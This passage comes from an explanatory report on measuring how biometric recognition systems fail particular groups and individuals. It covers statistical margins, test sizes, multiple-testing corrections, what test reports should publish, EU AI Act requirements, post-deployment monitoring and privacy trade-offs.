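5. Treat a group as different if its rate is further from the overall rate than the margin.

The margin is based on the largest change in any group, so it allows for some group having an unusual result by chance. The same margin covers groups defined by sex, age and ethnicity together, even though each person belongs to a group of each kind.

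Schuckers and colleagues tested their method on police mugshots of 13,160 people, using a freely available matcher and a very loose threshold, with a false match rate (FMR) of 10%. The overall false non-match rate (FNMR) was 2.96% and the margin was 0.94 percentage points, so rates between about 2.0% and 3.9% counted as ordinary. Women (5.66%) and white people (5.30%) were outside that range, while all three age groups were inside it. In a separate analysis of age alone, which had a narrower margin, people aged 17 to 30 stood out at 3.47%. Because the choice of analysis can change which groups stand out, Schuckers and colleagues tell testers to choose one analysis in advance.

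The test covered each characteristic separately, so it doesn't show whether women and white people did badly for separate reasons. If the matcher had particular trouble with white women, their results could have raised the error rates for both groups. A tester who relied on these results alone might wrongly conclude that Black women were at high risk, or overlook a high risk that they did face.

### When "no significant difference" means too few people

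A difference is statistically significant if it would be unlikely to arise by chance when the groups' true rates are equal. A result that isn't significant may mean that the rates are close, or only that the test was too small to detect a difference.

Suppose a system misses 1% of attempts by one group and 3% by another, and the correlation between attempts by the same person, r, is 0.3. A test with 100 people from each group, making ten attempts each, would find a significant difference only about 38% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 280 people per group. Two sexes, three ethnicities and four age bands make 24 combinations, so a test with that many people in each would need about 6,800.

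Schuckers and colleagues simulated how the margin depends on the number of people tested. In these results the overall FNMR is 2.5%, everyone makes ten attempts, r is 0.2 and there are 13 groups:

| People tested | Margin in percentage points | Margin as a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.1 | 308 |
| 800 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 1,200 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

With 400 people, about the size of the British police tests, a group would have to fail more than 5.6% of the time to stand out from an overall rate of 2.5%. The ratio is useless at that size, because 308 times 2.5% would exceed 100%. The international standard for comparing groups, ISO/IEC 19795-10, includes ratios among its measures, but when there are few errors, a ratio can look alarming or reassuring by chance.

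Under the National Physical Laboratory's rule, an algorithm counts as equitable if the test finds no significant difference, so a smaller test is easier to pass. A better rule would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within that limit. If the limit is one percentage point and the interval runs from −0.7 to 1.7, the result would be inconclusive. Suppliers would then benefit from testing more people, because a small test produces an interval too wide to pass.

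Running many tests creates the opposite problem, because some will show a difference by chance. In the Corsight evaluation, the laboratory tested for differences by sex, ethnicity, age, and sex and ethnicity combined. It did this for both correct and false alerts, making eight tests at each of two thresholds. If the eight were independent and there were no real differences, at least one would still be significant at the 5% level about a third of the time. The laboratory acknowledged the problem but did not correct for it, noting that corrections make real differences harder to detect.

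A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.6%. At a threshold of 40, the difference between ethnic groups in correct alerts had a p-value of 4.3%, so it would no longer be significant. The differences in false alerts by sex, ethnicity and age, with p-values of 0.3% or less, would remain significant. At a threshold where only three people had false alerts, the test was already weak, and the correction would further reduce its ability to detect a difference.

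### What to publish beside the average

Mansfield and Wayman ask testers to report the number of volunteers, visits and attempts, the volunteers' demographics, the time between enrolment and testing, the thresholds and any data they excluded. Their list does not include how the errors fell on individuals. A fuller report could add the items in this table, which shows how they might look for an imaginary test with an r of 0.3:

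| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Average FNMR, with an interval from resampling people | 1.0% (0.6% to 1.4%) |
| People who could not enrol | 4 of 1,004 |
| People with 0, 1, 2, 3 to 9, and 10 or more failures | 944, 21, 10, 21 and 4 |
| Share of all failures from the worst 1% of people | 49% (about 10% expected with equal risk) |
| People who failed on at least three of the five days | 17 (fewer than 1 expected with equal risk) |
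| Worst group, with its interval | Women over 65: 3.0% (0.5% to 5.5%) |
| People with three or more failures who also had them with another supplier's matcher | 12 of 25 (fewer than 1 expected by chance) |

The expected values matter because some people collect more failures than others even with equal risk, as in system A.

The interval for the worst group, women over 65, is wide enough to include the overall average. The data are compatible with the system working as well for these women as it does on average, or with it failing them five times as often. The tester could settle this by recruiting more women over 65, which is more useful than leaving the group out of the report. The interval should also be wider, because the tester picked the worst group after seeing the results and the interval doesn't account for that.

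Testing whether different products fail the same people shows whether those people could get in by using another product. This requires running the same saved samples through at least two matchers, which suppliers may not allow their competitors to do. A public laboratory that tests many algorithms on the same images can do this more easily. The National Physical Laboratory could do it for its 401 volunteers without collecting new data.

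For false matches, the report should also give the largest number of people falsely matched to any one template, and the largest number of templates falsely matched by any one person's samples. These would reveal a lamb (someone many others are mistaken for) or a wolf (someone mistaken for many others) that a false match rate of one in a million would hide.

### What the standards and EU law require

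ISO/IEC 19795-10 covers differences between demographic groups, not between individuals. A tester can follow the general testing standards without publishing person-level results. The Corsight evaluation, for example, conformed to parts 1 and 2 of ISO/IEC 19795, and the laboratory calculated an error rate for each volunteer. But its report gives only the averages and standard errors of those rates and the number of volunteers with at least one false alert.

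Under the European Union's AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must give instructions to the organisations that use it. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, requires these instructions to include the system's level of accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the supplier intends it to be used.

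Article 13 is weaker than it sounds. It does not specify when performance figures for "specific persons" are appropriate, which measures a supplier should use or how large the test should be. "Specific persons" might cover people with a particular injury or disability, but the article doesn't clearly require a distribution of person-level error rates. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, so a traveller or a passer-by has no right under this article to see them. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, covers systems that identify people at a distance but excludes those that only verify a claimed identity. A fingerprint check at a door would therefore not usually count as high-risk just because it is biometric.

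The duty doesn't apply yet either. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the timetable updated in October 2026, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products. Suppliers who follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write, will be presumed to comply. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. Buyers who want person-level results before the rules start will have to ask for them in their contracts, as will buyers outside the EU.

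### After deployment

A test covers a sample of people for a few weeks, but a deployed verification system can count failures for every account. Some of those rejections may be correct, because the person at the scanner may be an impostor. If the system has a fallback, it usually resolves this, since a rejection was probably false if the person then proved their identity with a card or to a member of staff.

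The owner could then look for accounts with three or more false rejections in the last 20 attempts. Among 100,000 users who all run a 1% risk, about 100 would meet this threshold by chance in any 20 attempts. Flagging them does little harm if the owner responds by offering to retake the enrolment photograph. If the new photograph doesn't help, the owner should offer a permanent alternative and keep counting these people in the error rate. The owner should also keep a few very frequent users from dominating the average, a problem that Mansfield and Wayman raise.

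Before installing a software update, the owner can run the old and new matchers on the same saved samples and list the people whose failures increase sharply, even if the average failure rate has fallen.

Live cameras are harder to monitor because the operator doesn't know who the passers-by are. The operator can still count false alerts for each photograph on the watchlist. Doing so would quickly have exposed the Rite Aid image that set off hundreds of alerts. Officers could also ask everyone they stop by mistake whether it has happened before. To find missed matches, the operator needs to put volunteers on the watchlist and have them walk past the cameras on different days.

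In the EU, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after sale under a written plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires the Commission to publish guidance on these plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start for Annex III systems. The template could usefully include a count of people the system repeatedly fails, which suppliers of verification systems could easily produce.

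### The privacy cost

Tracking errors by person and by group requires keeping data that many people would rather not have stored. A leaked record linking someone's ethnicity, biometric data and recognition errors could lead to discrimination. A list of "lambs", the people who are easy to impersonate, would also help an attacker.

EU law treats ethnicity as a special category of personal data, with extra protection. Regulation 2026/1744 allows suppliers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must use safeguards such as pseudonyms and strict access limits, must not share the data with other parties, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The regulation gives the same permission to organisations that use high-risk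 systems and to suppliers of other AI systems, but does not oblige them to look for bias.

These conditions protect people but make some of the checks described here harder. Suppliers that can't share ethnicity data with each other can't easily find out whether they fail the same members of a group. Deleting the data after a correction makes it harder to check a year later whether the correction still works. An independent laboratory with its own consenting volunteers avoids much of this difficulty.

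Finding the individuals a system fails requires less sensitive data than comparing groups. To find out that the system fails one user half the time, the owner needs a pseudonym and a count, but not the user's ethnicity or age. An owner could therefore monitor failures by person continuously and collect demographic data only from volunteers in occasional tests. In the British tests, the Metropolitan Police's data office holds the table that links volunteers' names to their test identifiers, so the testers can work without the names.

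Publishing detailed results can still expose a volunteer. If a report gives the distribution of errors for a group of three people, anyone who knows who took part may be able to work out which of them the system always rejects. For small groups, the tester could publish the group's error rate and its uncertainty interval but give the distribution only for the whole sample. This hides some detail about the people who are hardest to recruit, which is another reason to recruit more of them.
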